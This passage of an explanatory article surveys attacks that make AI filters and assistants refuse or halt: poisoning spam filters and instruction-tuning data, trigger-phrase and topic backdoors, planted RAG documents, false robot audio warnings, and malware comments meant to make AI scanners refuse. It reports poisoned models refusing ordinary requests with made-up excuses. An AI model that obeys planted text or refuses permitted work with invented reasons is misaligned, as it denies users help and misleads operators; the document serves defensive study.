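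Apple designed the threshold for accidental errors. It had compared 100 million harmless photographs with the list and found three false matches, but to be cautious it assumed a rate of one in a million. At that rate, someone with a million photos would expect one false match, and the chance of 30 or more would be roughly 1 in 10³³ if the errors were independent. The calculation doesn't apply to an attacker, who can produce 30 false matches on purpose.

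The attacker would still have to obtain hashes from the list and get the pictures into the victim's photo library. Apple kept the list secret, but the technology blog Educated Guesswork points out that anyone who had a listed image could compute its hash with NeuralHash.

In response to the first collisions, Apple told Motherboard that the extracted code was a generic version, not the final one. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too. Apple also pointed to the second hash, which it would run on its servers and keep secret. Schneier on Security's *More on Apple’s iPhone Backdoor* (2021) expressed doubt that this check was part of the original design, because the first specification didn't mention it.

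The second hash would probably have stopped most simple collisions, even if Apple added it late. 9to5Mac quotes a test in which CLIP, an independent image model, wasn't fooled by a colliding pair. Shi and colleagues' pictures likewise rarely worked on a second guard. An attacker would have to fool both systems with the same picture, without access to the one on Apple's servers. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at the International Computer Science Institute, told Motherboard that attackers could only annoy Apple's reviewers with "garbage images" until the company filtered them out.

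Struppek and colleagues also suggest a private second hash, but warn that the provider would then need the ability to decrypt users' pictures. Apple's design reduced this problem by letting its servers decrypt only matching photos, and only once the number of matches passed the threshold.

Apple delayed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023). IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023) reports that the company later said scanning could give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit and lead to bulk surveillance. Neither reason involves collisions. Because Apple never launched the system, outsiders could not test whether forged matches would get past the second hash.

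## Poisoned training data that teaches refusal

An attacker who can't change what users submit may still be able to change the filter. A learned filter imitates its training examples, so it will start to block permitted content if it is trained on enough examples in which such content is marked as forbidden. The optimised texts that Zhang and colleagues used against Llama Guard left the model unchanged and had to be present in every request, whereas a poisoned filter can block requests that contain nothing from the attacker.

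### Spam that blocks ordinary mail

The clearest early case is an attack on SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues described the attack in 2008 in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains SpamBayes on everyone's mail. The attacker sends emails full of ordinary words, and the organisation correctly labels them as spam. At the next retraining, SpamBayes learns to associate those words with spam.

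SpamBayes gives each word w a score between 0 and 1. Let S and H be the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training data, and S(w) and H(w) the numbers that contain w. Before some smoothing for rare words, the score is

P(w) = [S(w)/S] / [S(w)/S + H(w)/H].

Suppose a hospital trains its spam filter on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails. An attacker then sends the hospital 100 emails, each containing a whole English dictionary. If the hospital retrains the filter with these emails included, they make up about 1% of the training data.

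| Word | Legitimate emails with the word | Spam with the word, before and after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| please | 1,000 | 100 → 200 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| vaccine | 40 | 4 → 104 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| refrigerate | 10 | 1 → 101 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The spam score of "please" hardly changes because so many legitimate emails contain the word. "Vaccine" and "refrigerate" become signs of spam, although the hospital's real correspondence hasn't changed. A supplier's email about storing vaccines would contain many such words. SpamBayes combines the scores of up to 150 words, choosing those furthest from neutral, so the email could end up in the spam folder.

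Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a training set of 10,000 real emails, half of them spam. The attack emails contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. With 101 attack emails, about 1% of the total, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The researchers judged that most users would then gain nothing from keeping the filter. The Usenet list did more damage than a dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings.

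The attack emails were 1% of the messages but a much larger share of the text. When they were 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. Limiting the length of training emails would probably have made the attack much harder.

A second version of the attack targets one expected message. In Nelson and colleagues' example, a contractor tries to stop a client from receiving a rival's bid by sending the client spam that mentions the rival's company, products and employees. They tested this on 20 target emails with an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker sent 300 emails and guessed 30% of the words in the target, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. (The paper gives 300 emails as 16% of the original training data, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified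 the target 32% of the time.

The narrower attack is also harder to detect. Nelson and colleagues tried training the filter with and without each new email, and rejecting any email that made it misclassify much more of the existing mail. In a small test, this caught every dictionary email and rejected no ordinary spam. But it couldn't distinguish the targeted emails from ordinary spam, because they make the filter misclassify a message that hasn't arrived yet.

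### Teaching a chatbot to make excuses

Chatbots learn from pairs of requests and replies, so an attacker can add pairs in which the reply is a refusal. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), by Shu and colleagues, tested this on instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. This stage uses far less data than earlier training, and anonymous volunteers supply some of it.

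Shu and colleagues generated poisoned training examples automatically. They took an ordinary request, told GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain why it couldn't answer, and paired its excuse with the original request, leaving out the added instruction. They poisoned between 1% and 10% of a set of 52,000 examples, then used the set to train three sizes of OPT, an open model from Meta.

The poisoned models also gave made-up excuses for refusing new questions. In one reply, a model declined to name the largest US state because it couldn't browse the internet. In another, a model refused to give advice on a broken air conditioner because it had no access to the machine. A clean model answered the same questions. Shu and colleagues counted only refusals that gave a reason, since a plausible reason makes users less likely to suspect a fault. By this measure, training on varied excuses worked much better than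 training on a fixed apology, which taught the models to refuse without giving a reason.

The excuses also read naturally. Their average perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, was 3.68, compared with 3.90 for the original answers and 8.32 for the fixed apology. A check for garbled text would therefore miss the excuses, but a check for helpfulness might catch some of them. GPT-4 gave the excuses an average rating of 4.36, compared with 8.07 for clean replies, though ratings varied widely within each group.

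Shu and colleagues also argue that the attack is hard to notice because the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests. The results on the MMLU exam questions are weak evidence for this. The clean model scored 25.39%, and guessing among four options would score 25%, so the test measured almost no knowledge that poisoning could have reduced. A multiple-choice test may also fail to show that a model often refuses requests in conversation.

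### Ten examples and a trigger phrase

Zhang and colleagues needed far fewer examples to make GPT-3.5 refuse safe requests. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a copy of a model on their own data. Their simplest attack used 10 poisoned samples, each pairing a safe request with a short apology and refusal. GPT-3.5 then refused 57.4% of the safe test requests, while GPT-4o refused only 2.3%.

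They also tried a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that is meant to appear only when a request contains a chosen phrase, called the trigger. The training samples come in two kinds:

- a safe request with a normal answer
- a safe request with the trigger in front of it and a refusal as the answer.

If the two requests differ only in the trigger, and one is answered while the other is refused, training pushes the model to make its refusal depend on the trigger. In principle, a company could test the model on thousands of ordinary requests and find nothing wrong, and the refusals would start only when someone installed a prompt template containing the phrase.

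With 20 samples and the trigger at the start of each test request, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of them and GPT-4o refused 12.5%. The paper's introduction rounds the GPT-3.5 figure to 78% and describes the model as denying requests "universally", but this rate applies only when the trigger is present.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the backdoor makes the attack more effective, but the two attacks used different numbers of samples, so the trigger may not account for the whole difference. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how often the backdoored models refused requests without the trigger. The experiment therefore shows that the models refused many requests containing the trigger, but not that refusals were limited to those requests.

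Zhang and colleagues used only a small number of poisoned samples, but they don't mention mixing them with a larger clean dataset. If the models trained on the poisoned samples alone, the result applies better to a malicious insider or a wholly fake dataset than to 10 bad examples among thousands. The attacker also needs access twice, first to the training data and later to the user's request. The backdoor is easy to hide, though, because the trigger can be an ordinary polite sentence that few people would question in a template.

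### Refusing one topic

An attacker who uses a topic as the trigger doesn't need access to requests. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) trained models to refuse harmless requests about men, the Democratic Party, gamers or lawyers. They imagine an attacker who publishes a poisoned adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers download to customise a model.

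The main dataset had 10,000 examples, of which 8,500 were general requests, 300 taught ordinary safety and 1,200 were for the attack. Some examples repeated a refused request with a different group, such as women instead of men, and gave a normal answer. This taught the model to refuse based on the group rather than the kind of question.

With this dataset, four models refused on average between 87.75% and 90.5% of requests about the chosen topics, but only about 2% of unrelated ones. When Al Mamun and colleagues reduced the poison to 2% of the data, Llama 2 7B still refused 68% of the targeted requests. A narrower target required even less poisoned data. At 0.2%, the same model refused 73% of requests about the Democratic Party's healthcare policy, and Llama 3.1 8B refused 76%.

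In a dataset of 10,000, 0.2% is 20 examples. But Al Mamun and colleagues describe training for 100 passes through the data, so their models may have processed each poisoned example 100 times. Shu and colleagues used three passes. A developer who trained for fewer than 100 passes might see a weaker effect.

The percentage of training data that is poisoned may also be a poor guide to what an attacker needs. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) studied pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the data. One of its experiments used 250 poisoned documents. The backdoors it studied made models produce useless text or switch from English to German, so the finding may not carry over to refusals.

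The refusals can survive later training by an innocent developer. Al Mamun and colleagues trained a poisoned model further on 1,000 harmless examples about cricket, and after 150 passes it still refused 19% to 27% of requests about the four topics. They also built a medical assistant by training a poisoned model on 10,000 doctor-patient conversations. When 1% of the earlier training data was poisoned, the assistant refused 23% of medical questions from South Asian patients but rarely refused the same questions from patients of other ethnicities.

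Poisoning can harm people who never use the model. Al Mamun and colleagues tested a CV screening system with 1% of the training data poisoned. It rejected 27% of suitable candidates from Stanford University, but 2% when the researchers changed only the name of the university. The model had learned to refuse to summarise the Stanford CVs, and the next step gave its output low scores because it contained no qualifications.

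Existing detectors mostly missed this poison. One that looks for unusual activations identified older kinds of backdoor with 98% to 100% accuracy, but its accuracy on the new attack was only 5% to 13%. The lower figure is probably the share of poisoned refusals it caught. It can't be ordinary accuracy on a test with equal numbers of normal and poisoned cases, because a detector wrong that often would work well if its verdicts were reversed. The detector was trained on refusals about men but tested on refusals about the Democratic Party, so its training included no examples of the tested topic.

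### Why refusal is cheap to teach

Al Mamun and colleagues explain the small amount of poison by the fact that safety training has already taught the model how to refuse. They measure the necessary change with KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution is from another. Raising the probability of some type of reply from p to α requires a change of at least

α ln(α/p) + (1 − α) ln[(1 − α)/(1 − p)].

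Suppose a model has a 1% chance of refusing a harmless question, and an attacker wants to raise this to 90%. The model's output distribution must change by at least about 3.8 nats, measured by KL divergence. Raising the chance of a particular false answer from one in a million to 90% requires a change of at least about 12.1 nats. This minimum can be higher if the attacker wants to control the wording of the false answer, whereas almost any refusal will do.

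They checked this by training Llama 2 7B on 100 prompts paired either with refusals or with answers it was unlikely to give. Learning the refusals required smaller changes to the model's weights. The argument also implies that safety training makes this kind of poisoning easier, since a model that had never learned to refuse would start with a much lower p.

### Keeping the refusals within bounds

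Training a model to refuse some requests can easily make it refuse others that the trainer didn't intend. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a case with no attacker. After training on harmful political prompts alone, a model wrongly refused 74% of the safe questions in XSTest, up from 2%. When the study added harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, with proper answers, wrong refusals on a separate set of closely matched prompts fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while correct refusals fell from 91.9% to 87.7%.

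The harmless examples have to resemble the refused ones to have this effect. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* compared 248 matched examples with about 22,000 general ones, and the smaller set gave a much better balance between safety and over-refusal. An attacker who wants to censor a single topic has to include matched examples, or the model may refuse so much else that its owner notices, but an attacker who wants the model to refuse everything can leave them out.

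Backdoors can affect prompts without the trigger in the same way. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) found that models trained on the targeted-refusal data in BackdoorLLM, a published collection of backdoor attacks, often gave the planted refusal even when the trigger was absent. This makes the attack easier to discover, but it may still be hard to remove. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that refusal backdoors were harder to suppress than other kinds, probably because they reuse parts of the model that also produce legitimate refusals. If so, a crude repair could weaken the model's real safety training.

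### Retraining on what attackers send

The SpamBayes attacker could poison the filter just by sending emails, because the organisation collected them and trained on them. Some newer safety systems have a similar weakness. In an approach called Rapid Response, a developer who discovers a new jailbreak has a language model write many variations of it, then retrains a jailbreak detector on them. *Rapid Poison* (2026) attacked this process by planting instructions that made the language model add harmless features to the variations, such as a subject area, a text format or a name. The detector learned to associate these features with jailbreaks and then flagged harmless queries that contained them.

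This attack resembles the SpamBayes attack because the operator again has good reason to label the attacker's material as forbidden. It is also more realistic than an attack that requires control of a company's fine-tuning data, since anyone who can send a jailbreak may be able to influence the next version of the detector.

In a coordinated false-reporting attack, a group of users would report someone else's permitted content as harmful, so the labels would be wrong from the start, unlike those on the spam emails. Training directly on these reports could still shift the filter. Suppose 100 accounts each report a different harmless post containing the word "vaccine". In the invented mail example, adding those 100 posts to the forbidden class would raise the word's score from 0.09 to 0.72, the same increase the dictionary emails caused.

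If the reports go to human reviewers first, the reviewers can reject them, and the posts may enter the training data with the correct label. The attackers could still succeed for a while if the service hides reported posts until someone has checked them, or if the reviewers are too busy to check carefully. That would block permitted content without changing the filter. The SpamBayes experiments and *Rapid Poison* show that attackers can exploit retraining, but neither tested false reports, so they don't show that reporting campaigns do this in practice.

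## Planted text that stops search assistants and robots

An attacker can also plant text in the documents that a model reads while it works, without changing the model or its training data. Many question-answering tools consult such documents for every question, and some take them from sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit, where anyone can post.

### How a search assistant picks its documents

These tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In advance, the operator runs every document through an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. When a question arrives, the system does three things:

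1. It computes the question's embedding.
2. It compares this with the stored embeddings and fetches the k most similar documents, often five.
3. It puts the question and the documents into a prompt, and a language model answers from them.

Suppose the hospital pharmacist asks how long a vaccine keeps outside the refrigerator, and the five closest documents have similarities of 0.84, 0.81, 0.79, 0.76 and 0.74. If someone plants a document with a similarity of 0.90, it ranks first and displaces the one at 0.74. The other four may still contain the answer, so the planted document also has to make the model refuse despite them.

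The attack therefore has two conditions. If R(q) is the set of documents that the system fetches for a question q, and p is the planted document, the attack succeeds if

p is in R(q), and the model's reply to q and R(q) is a refusal.

The success rate is the share of questions for which the system fetches p, multiplied by the share of those that the model then refuses. If the shares are 90% and 80%, the attack blocks 72% of the questions.

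The first condition is easy to meet if the attacker knows the question, because no text is more similar to a question than the question itself. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, copied each question to the top of its planted document, and the system fetched over 97% of these documents. It never fetched a planted document for a different question, so each document could block only one question. Rewording the questions greatly weakened the attack. The system usually still fetched about two-thirds of the documents, but they blocked only 2% to 16% of the reworded questions.

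### Jamming by trial and error

Shafran and colleagues call their attack jamming. They suggest that a business owner might use it to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries, or that someone with a criminal record might use it to hide news articles about their crimes. Malware authors can plant text in their code for a similar reason. A refusal suits these purposes better than a false answer because it contains nothing to fact-check.

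The program adds 50 meaningless tokens after the copied question. In each round, it picks one of these tokens at random, tries 32 replacements for it, and asks the target system the question with each version of the document. It keeps the version that produces the reply closest to a chosen refusal. Each document took an average of 160 rounds, or about 5,000 queries. The attacker must be able to edit the document throughout this process.

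The test used 100 questions from each of two public collections, Natural Questions, with 2.6 million Wikipedia documents, and MS MARCO, with 8.8 million web documents. Across six open models and two embedding models, the attack blocked 28% to 73% of the questions that the system had answered before. Llama 2 7B was among the easiest to jam, at 58% to 72%, and Mistral 7B was among the hardest, at 28% to 45%.

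These figures count lost answers, whatever the cause. The program counted "I don't know" as a success even when the goal was a safety refusal. One printed example shows a useless answer that didn't involve a content filter. Llama 2 replied that its documents didn't give the number of seasons of a television series.

Shafran and colleagues also argue that models with better safety scores are easier to jam, since a model that avoids harmful replies refuses more readily. Their evidence is weak. On one benchmark, Llama 2 7B scored best at avoiding toxic language and was the easiest to jam, but the comparison included only three models, and two other benchmarks showed no such correlation.

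### Planting a forbidden question

*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes MutedRAG, an attack that deliberately triggers a model's safety training. The attack places a plainly forbidden request after the copied question, along with an instruction to deal with that request instead. If the model obeys, it correctly refuses the forbidden request but leaves the user's question unanswered.

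With one planted text per question and no knowledge of the embedding model, the attack blocked 65% to 97% of 4,232 questions from HotpotQA, a third public collection, depending on which of eight models answered. It blocked 25% to 69% on NQ and 25% to 65% on MS MARCO. It blocked 79% of GPT-4's answers on HotpotQA but about 25% on each of the other two collections.

Retrieval doesn't explain this gap, because GPT-4 refused only 27% of the NQ questions even when the system had fetched the planted text. HotpotQA questions typically require facts from several documents, and Suo and colleagues discarded 43% of them because the assistant couldn't answer them without an attack. On the rest, the model may often have been close to refusing already.

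An attacker who has the embedding model can use one planted text against several similar questions. Suo and colleagues grouped the HotpotQA questions into 785 clusters and planted one text for each cluster, or about one for every five questions. GPT-3.5 then refused to answer 91.9% of the questions.

MutedRAG depends on prompt injection, however, because the model has nothing to refuse unless it first follows an instruction in a document. Newer models follow such instructions much less often. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, repeated the attack and found that it still blocked 68% to 75% of Llama 3 8B's answers but only 2% to 6% of GPT-5.2's.

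### Inventing a reason to refuse

In TabooRAG, Li and colleagues' own attack, a language model writes a factual-looking document that presents the subject of the question as dangerous, discriminatory or legally restricted. If the question asks who someone is, for example, the document might describe an invented court order protecting that person's identity. The document contains no instruction, but it gives the assistant an apparent reason to refuse.

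The attacker tests each draft on a private RAG system with a stand-in model and revises it until it ranks near the top and the stand-in refuses to answer. He plants the document only after this testing, so the target's operator sees no suspicious queries beforehand. Producing a document took about nine calls to language models, compared with 3,913 for Shafran and colleagues' method in the same tests.

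Li and colleagues tested TabooRAG on nine models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using 200 questions from each of the three collections. It blocked between 46.0% and 94.5% of the answers, with an average of 66.2%. GPT-5.2 classified 508 of the 600 questions as far from any risky subject.

The table gives GPT-5.2's results for each of the two conditions. WDoS is an earlier attack that hides an order to refuse inside a safety warning.

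| Attack | NQ: fetched | NQ: blocked | HotpotQA: fetched | HotpotQA: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | 96.3% | 21.5% | 98.5% | 25.2% |
| MutedRAG | 94.4% | 5.6% | 100% | 4.6% |
| WDoS | 36.1% | 25.0% | 100% | 87.7% |
| TabooRAG | 82.4% | 76.3% | 100% | 94.5% |

The system nearly always fetched the documents planted by Jamming and MutedRAG, but these seldom caused a refusal. On NQ, GPT-5.2 refused about 69% of the time when the system fetched a WDoS document, but the system fetched few of them. TabooRAG did well at both getting fetched and causing refusals. Prompt-Guard, Meta's prompt-injection detector, reduced TabooRAG's average success across all nine models only from 66.2% to 62.1%, but it cut WDoS's success on GPT-5.2 to almost nothing.

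Fetching more documents can help or hurt the attacker. It gives the planted text a better chance of being fetched, but it also adds genuine text that supports an answer. Jamming documents were already almost certain to be fetched, and going from three documents to ten cut their success against Vicuna 7B from 72% to 26%. TabooRAG's planted text was less certain to be fetched, and its success rose as the system fetched more documents. Genuine text doesn't always weaken an attack that is already being fetched, though. MutedRAG also gained from fetching more documents on HotpotQA, where the system fetched nearly all of its planted texts anyway.

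Li and colleagues' percentages imply that only 65 of the 200 HotpotQA questions counted for GPT-5.2, because it hadn't answered the rest even without an attack. This weakens the 94.5% figure a little, since it rests on a small and perhaps unusual sample.

Most of the blocked answers were "I don't know" replies rather than open refusals. The assistants had instructions to give this reply if they found no answer, and Li and colleagues count it as a block. They examined 212 such replies, which would be about 85% of all blocks if they came from the main GPT-5.2 tests. When they repeated the tests without the instruction, 206 of the 212 became explicit refusals. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had been withholding the answer for safety reasons. That is likely in many cases, but a model that couldn't answer merely because its documents conflicted would also have to decline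 in other words once the instruction was gone.

### Does similar safety training explain the transfer?

Li and colleagues attribute TabooRAG's success on unfamiliar models to "alignment homogeneity". They argue that developers train their models to refuse similar kinds of requests, so a document that makes one model refuse will probably make others refuse too.

The attack's transfer between models is well supported. Li and colleagues optimised NQ documents on each of nine models and tested every set on all nine. Success averaged about 71% when the target was the model used for optimisation, and about 63% when it was a different model, with a range of 42.3% to 85.2%. Not knowing the target model lowered the attacker's success rate by only seven or eight percentage points. Documents optimised on the small Llama 3 8B blocked 83.3% of GPT-5.2's answers.

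Shafran and colleagues had found almost the reverse. Documents made for one of their six models blocked at most 19% of answers on another, and at most 13% on eight larger models, including versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Both results can be right, because trial and error finds odd strings of tokens that happen to disturb one model, whereas any competent model can interpret a readable claim that some information is restricted.

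But that explanation doesn't need safety training, since a careful librarian might also decline to answer after reading about a court order. Li and colleagues support their own explanation by reporting that the nine models tended to refuse on the same documents. The average agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.249, where chance gives about 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. The results for other developers' models also predicted fairly well which documents would work on a given model, scoring 0.803 where guessing would score 0.5. The overlap remained in 330 cases where the system had fetched the document, so it didn't arise merely because some documents never reached any of the models.

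This shows that the models share a weakness, but the cause could be that some planted documents are more convincing than others, or that some questions have poor genuine sources. Li and colleagues controlled for the words and word pairs in the documents, which rules out simple trigger words but doesn't measure how believable a document is.

In five open models, TabooRAG's documents also pushed the activations towards those of refused requests. This is better evidence of a refusal mechanism, but that mechanism may not concern safety, because the activation directions Joad and colleagues found for different kinds of refusal overlap.

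A more direct test would compare the same model with and without its safety training. Steinberg and Gal (2026) made this comparison in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, but for a different attack, in which false warnings stop a robot. They tested a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL from which someone had removed the internal directions associated with safety training. It halted in 14.5% of trials, and the ordinary version halted in 13.8%. For this attack and this model, the safety training that makes a chatbot refuse harmful requests was therefore not the main cause. The model may simply have learned to stop when told to. The result doesn't refute Li and colleagues, whose documents work in another way, but it is a reason not to assume that every cautious-looking response comes from safety training.

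### Warnings in a robot's audio channel

A robot controlled by a language model may receive a transcript of what its microphone picks up. If someone shouts that a person is in danger, the robot should stop. Steinberg and Gal point out that an attacker could play a similar warning through a hidden speaker, or break into a speech-to-text service and insert it into many robots' transcripts.

Steinberg and Gal tested the idea on a simulated household robot. For each decision, the model received a computer-generated picture of a room, a transcript, the conversation so far and a task such as fetching a baby's bottle, then chose one of 25 actions. The attack added a phrase to the transcript, chosen from 15 that they describe as one to five tokens long. Some phrases were orders to stop, in English or Chinese, and others reported hazards such as smoke. The experiment used no physical robot, speaker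 or microphone, so it measures only what the model decides once the words are in the transcript.

The four models were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Averaged over all models and conditions, each order stopped the robot in 8% to 34% of trials, and each hazard report in 2% to 11%. The most effective hazard report was about an overheating motor, which the model couldn't check against the picture. The two models from Chinese laboratories reacted most strongly to orders in Chinese, and the other two to orders in English.

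Steinberg and Gal compared three deployment modes:

- The operator's commands and all other speech arrive in one transcript.
- The transcript labels the operator as verified and other speakers as unknown.
- The operator types commands in a separate channel, and only other speech arrives as audio.

The models halted in 4.9% to 14.0% of trials in the first two modes and 2.2% to 3.9% in the third. Steinberg and Gal describe the false warnings as audio in all three modes, with only the operator's channel changing, but they sometimes present the results as a comparison between audio and text warnings. The results suggest that models give less weight to overheard speech when their real instructions come through a different channel.

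Two different warnings usually worked better than the same warning twice. The models halted in 66% to 97% of trials with different warnings, compared with 36% to 75% with repeated ones. Steinberg and Gal describe variety as two to eight times as effective, but these figures show a ratio of at most about two. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency, as safety engineers would with two sensors. The models' written reasoning fits this explanation, since it often mentions several kinds of warning. But as with Arditi and colleagues' yoga example, a model's stated reasons aren't strong evidence of the cause.

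### Ignoring false alarms and obeying real ones

Steinberg and Gal then tried seven system prompts, one that treated the audio as trustworthy and six intended as defences. The table covers the five most effective phrases. The first number in each cell is the percentage of attacks that halted the robot. The second also includes attacks that caused a false alert to a human or a reply that acknowledged the warning without continuing the task.

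| Instruction to the model | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 Nano | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the audio | 71 / 77 | 70 / 70 | 45 / 45 | 84 / 96 |
| Obey only registered voices | 39 / 44 | 41 / 75 | 57 / 59 | 94 / 100 |
| Check warnings against the camera | 13 / 31 | 10 / 11 | 71 / 71 | 28 / 86 |
| Become cautious instead of halting | 12 / 53 | 8 / 25 | 32 / 34 | 45 / 100 |
| Reason through four checks | 12 / 21 | 14 / 14 | 34 / 34 | 28 / 100 |
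| Treat all audio as unreliable | 5 / 5 | 2 / 27 | 30 / 34 | 10 / 98 |
| Require three signals in five seconds | 0 / 39 | 0 / 5 | 30 / 32 | 6 / 87 |

No prompt worked well on all four models. Telling InternVL to check warnings against the camera made it halt more often, and the rule about registered voices made both InternVL and Qwen halt more often. A model can't follow that rule because it can't recognise a voice from a transcript.

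Under several prompts, Qwen stopped halting but kept acknowledging the warnings, which also delays the task. Steinberg and Gal conclude that defences change the form of the disruption without removing it. That conclusion is too strong for Gemini, whose total disruption rate fell from 77% to 5% when the prompt told it to distrust all audio. It is also hard to assess for Qwen, which often gave similar replies without an attack. With the same prompt, the attack raised Qwen's disruption rate by only 31.5 percentage points, so about two-thirds of its decisions counted as disrupted without any attack. Zhou and colleagues' attack on agents also causes delay without a refusal, because it keeps a guardrail computing instead of changing its verdict.

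A robot prompted to distrust audio also ignores most real warnings. With that prompt, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard reports, and GPT-5 Nano to only 0.6%. The prompt may not be the only cause, since the planted hazard reports rarely halted the robots under any prompt. But a model that has only the words to go on can't ignore false warnings without also ignoring some real ones, because the two can be worded identically.

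It may even be right for the robot to halt when it suspects a trick. Let p be the chance that a warning is real, H the harm from ignoring a real one, and C the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is the better choice if

pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + H).

If ignoring a real warning is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the robot should halt whenever the probability that a warning is real is above about 0.1%. Even if an attacker sent 99 false warnings for every real one, obeying them all would still be better than ignoring them all. To do better, the robot would need a way to tell who is speaking or whether the hazard exists, and changing its prompt doesn't give it one.

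## Malware that makes AI scanners refuse

A malware scanner has to process text written by attackers, which a search assistant may never encounter. Many software teams now ask a language model to check a package, a bundle of ready-made code from a public registry, before they install it. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, considers this sensible because models can often explain in plain English what deliberately garbled code is meant to do. In 2026, researchers found several malicious programs containing text on forbidden subjects, apparently to make the model refuse to analyse the file.

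### How a refusal becomes a pass

In another invented example, the hospital's software team writes a script that sends each new package to a model and asks whether it is malicious. For a file x, the verdict v(x) can be "malicious", "clean" or, if the model refuses, nothing at all. The script could use either of two rules:

- Block x if v(x) is "malicious", and install it otherwise.
- Install x if v(x) is "clean", and block it otherwise.

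The rules give the same result unless the model refuses, in which case the first fails open and the second fails closed. A team that tested its script only on files the model analysed would not notice the difference.

A scanning script can easily treat a refusal as a clean result. It might search the model's reply for the word "malicious", which a stock apology doesn't contain, or check only for error codes and miss a refusal by Claude's classifiers.

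Earlier malware was written to get a false verdict from AI scanners rather than a refusal. In June 2025, someone uploaded a half-finished sample to VirusTotal, a site where people share suspicious files. Check Point, a security company, noticed that it contained text telling an AI model to report that it had found no malware. According to TechRadar's *This new malware has developed a spooky way*, Check Point tried the sample on an AI-based analysis system, which identified the malware anyway.

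Text on a forbidden subject can make an AI scanner refuse a file even if the model doesn't treat the text as true or follow its instructions. If a separate classifier checks the input, how the main model would assess the file may not matter. By contrast, MutedRAG, the attack on search assistants, worked only if the model followed a planted instruction. Training a model to ignore such instructions won't necessarily stop a classifier from flagging the subject.

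The text also doesn't interfere with the malware, because the attacker puts the text in a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program. A model usually receives the comment along with the rest of the file.

### The Hades packages

In early June 2026, the security company Socket discovered a set of malicious packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. The Hacker News (2026) reports 37 malicious files across 19 packages. According to SC Media, the campaign became known as Hades because the malware stored stolen data in online repositories labelled with references to Greek mythology. The malware closely resembled Shai-Hulud, a family of self-spreading programs that steal developers' passwords and access keys. A second wave on 8 June affected at least 29 packages, according to SecurityWeek.

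Raj (2026), in *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*, examined six second-wave packages that researchers use for genetics and machine learning. Their main script begins with a 99-line comment, a fake briefing containing a request for instructions for making biological and nuclear weapons. The malicious program is on line 101.

The script is about 5.4 million characters long. At four characters per token, that is over 1.3 million tokens, more than many models can process at once. A scanner that sends only the beginning of a long file would give the model the whole comment and just part of the program.

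An analysis quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) concludes that the comment could confuse a weak scanning system, or make it refuse or reach a verdict too early. It would not affect older methods, such as searching for known patterns or watching what the program does when it runs.

The wider campaign also tried other ways to defeat AI analysis. The Slovak security company ESET mentions a prompt, found by StepSecurity, that told models to report the package as clean. Leaked Shai-Hulud code contained Anthropic's test string, according to SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), a report on another malicious program. Attackers have good reason to prefer forbidden subjects to the test string, because Anthropic could disable the string without affecting ordinary users but can't simply stop blocking requests for weapons instructions.

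Raj reports that stolen credentials began to reach the attacker's account within 20 minutes of the six packages' release, and that his company, Endor Labs, had all six quarantined within 30 minutes. The theft isn't evidence that the comment worked, because a developer who installed a package without any AI check would have lost the same data.

These reports include only one test of the Hades comment, which Tom's Hardware calls "by no means scientific". Its article *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* describes a user on X who asked Anthropic's Fable model to scan the file and received a notice that the chat had been paused. The article also suggests that a developer who asked a chatbot about such a package might be told it was safe. A refusal seems unlikely to lead to that, because the developer would see the notice. The danger is greater when a program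 handles the reply and nobody reads it.

### Fake faults in macOS.Gaslight

SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, found a different kind of planted text in Mac malware that it named macOS.Gaslight. The malware steals saved browser data and passwords and lets an operator run commands on the victim's machine. SentinelLABS attributes it with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea.

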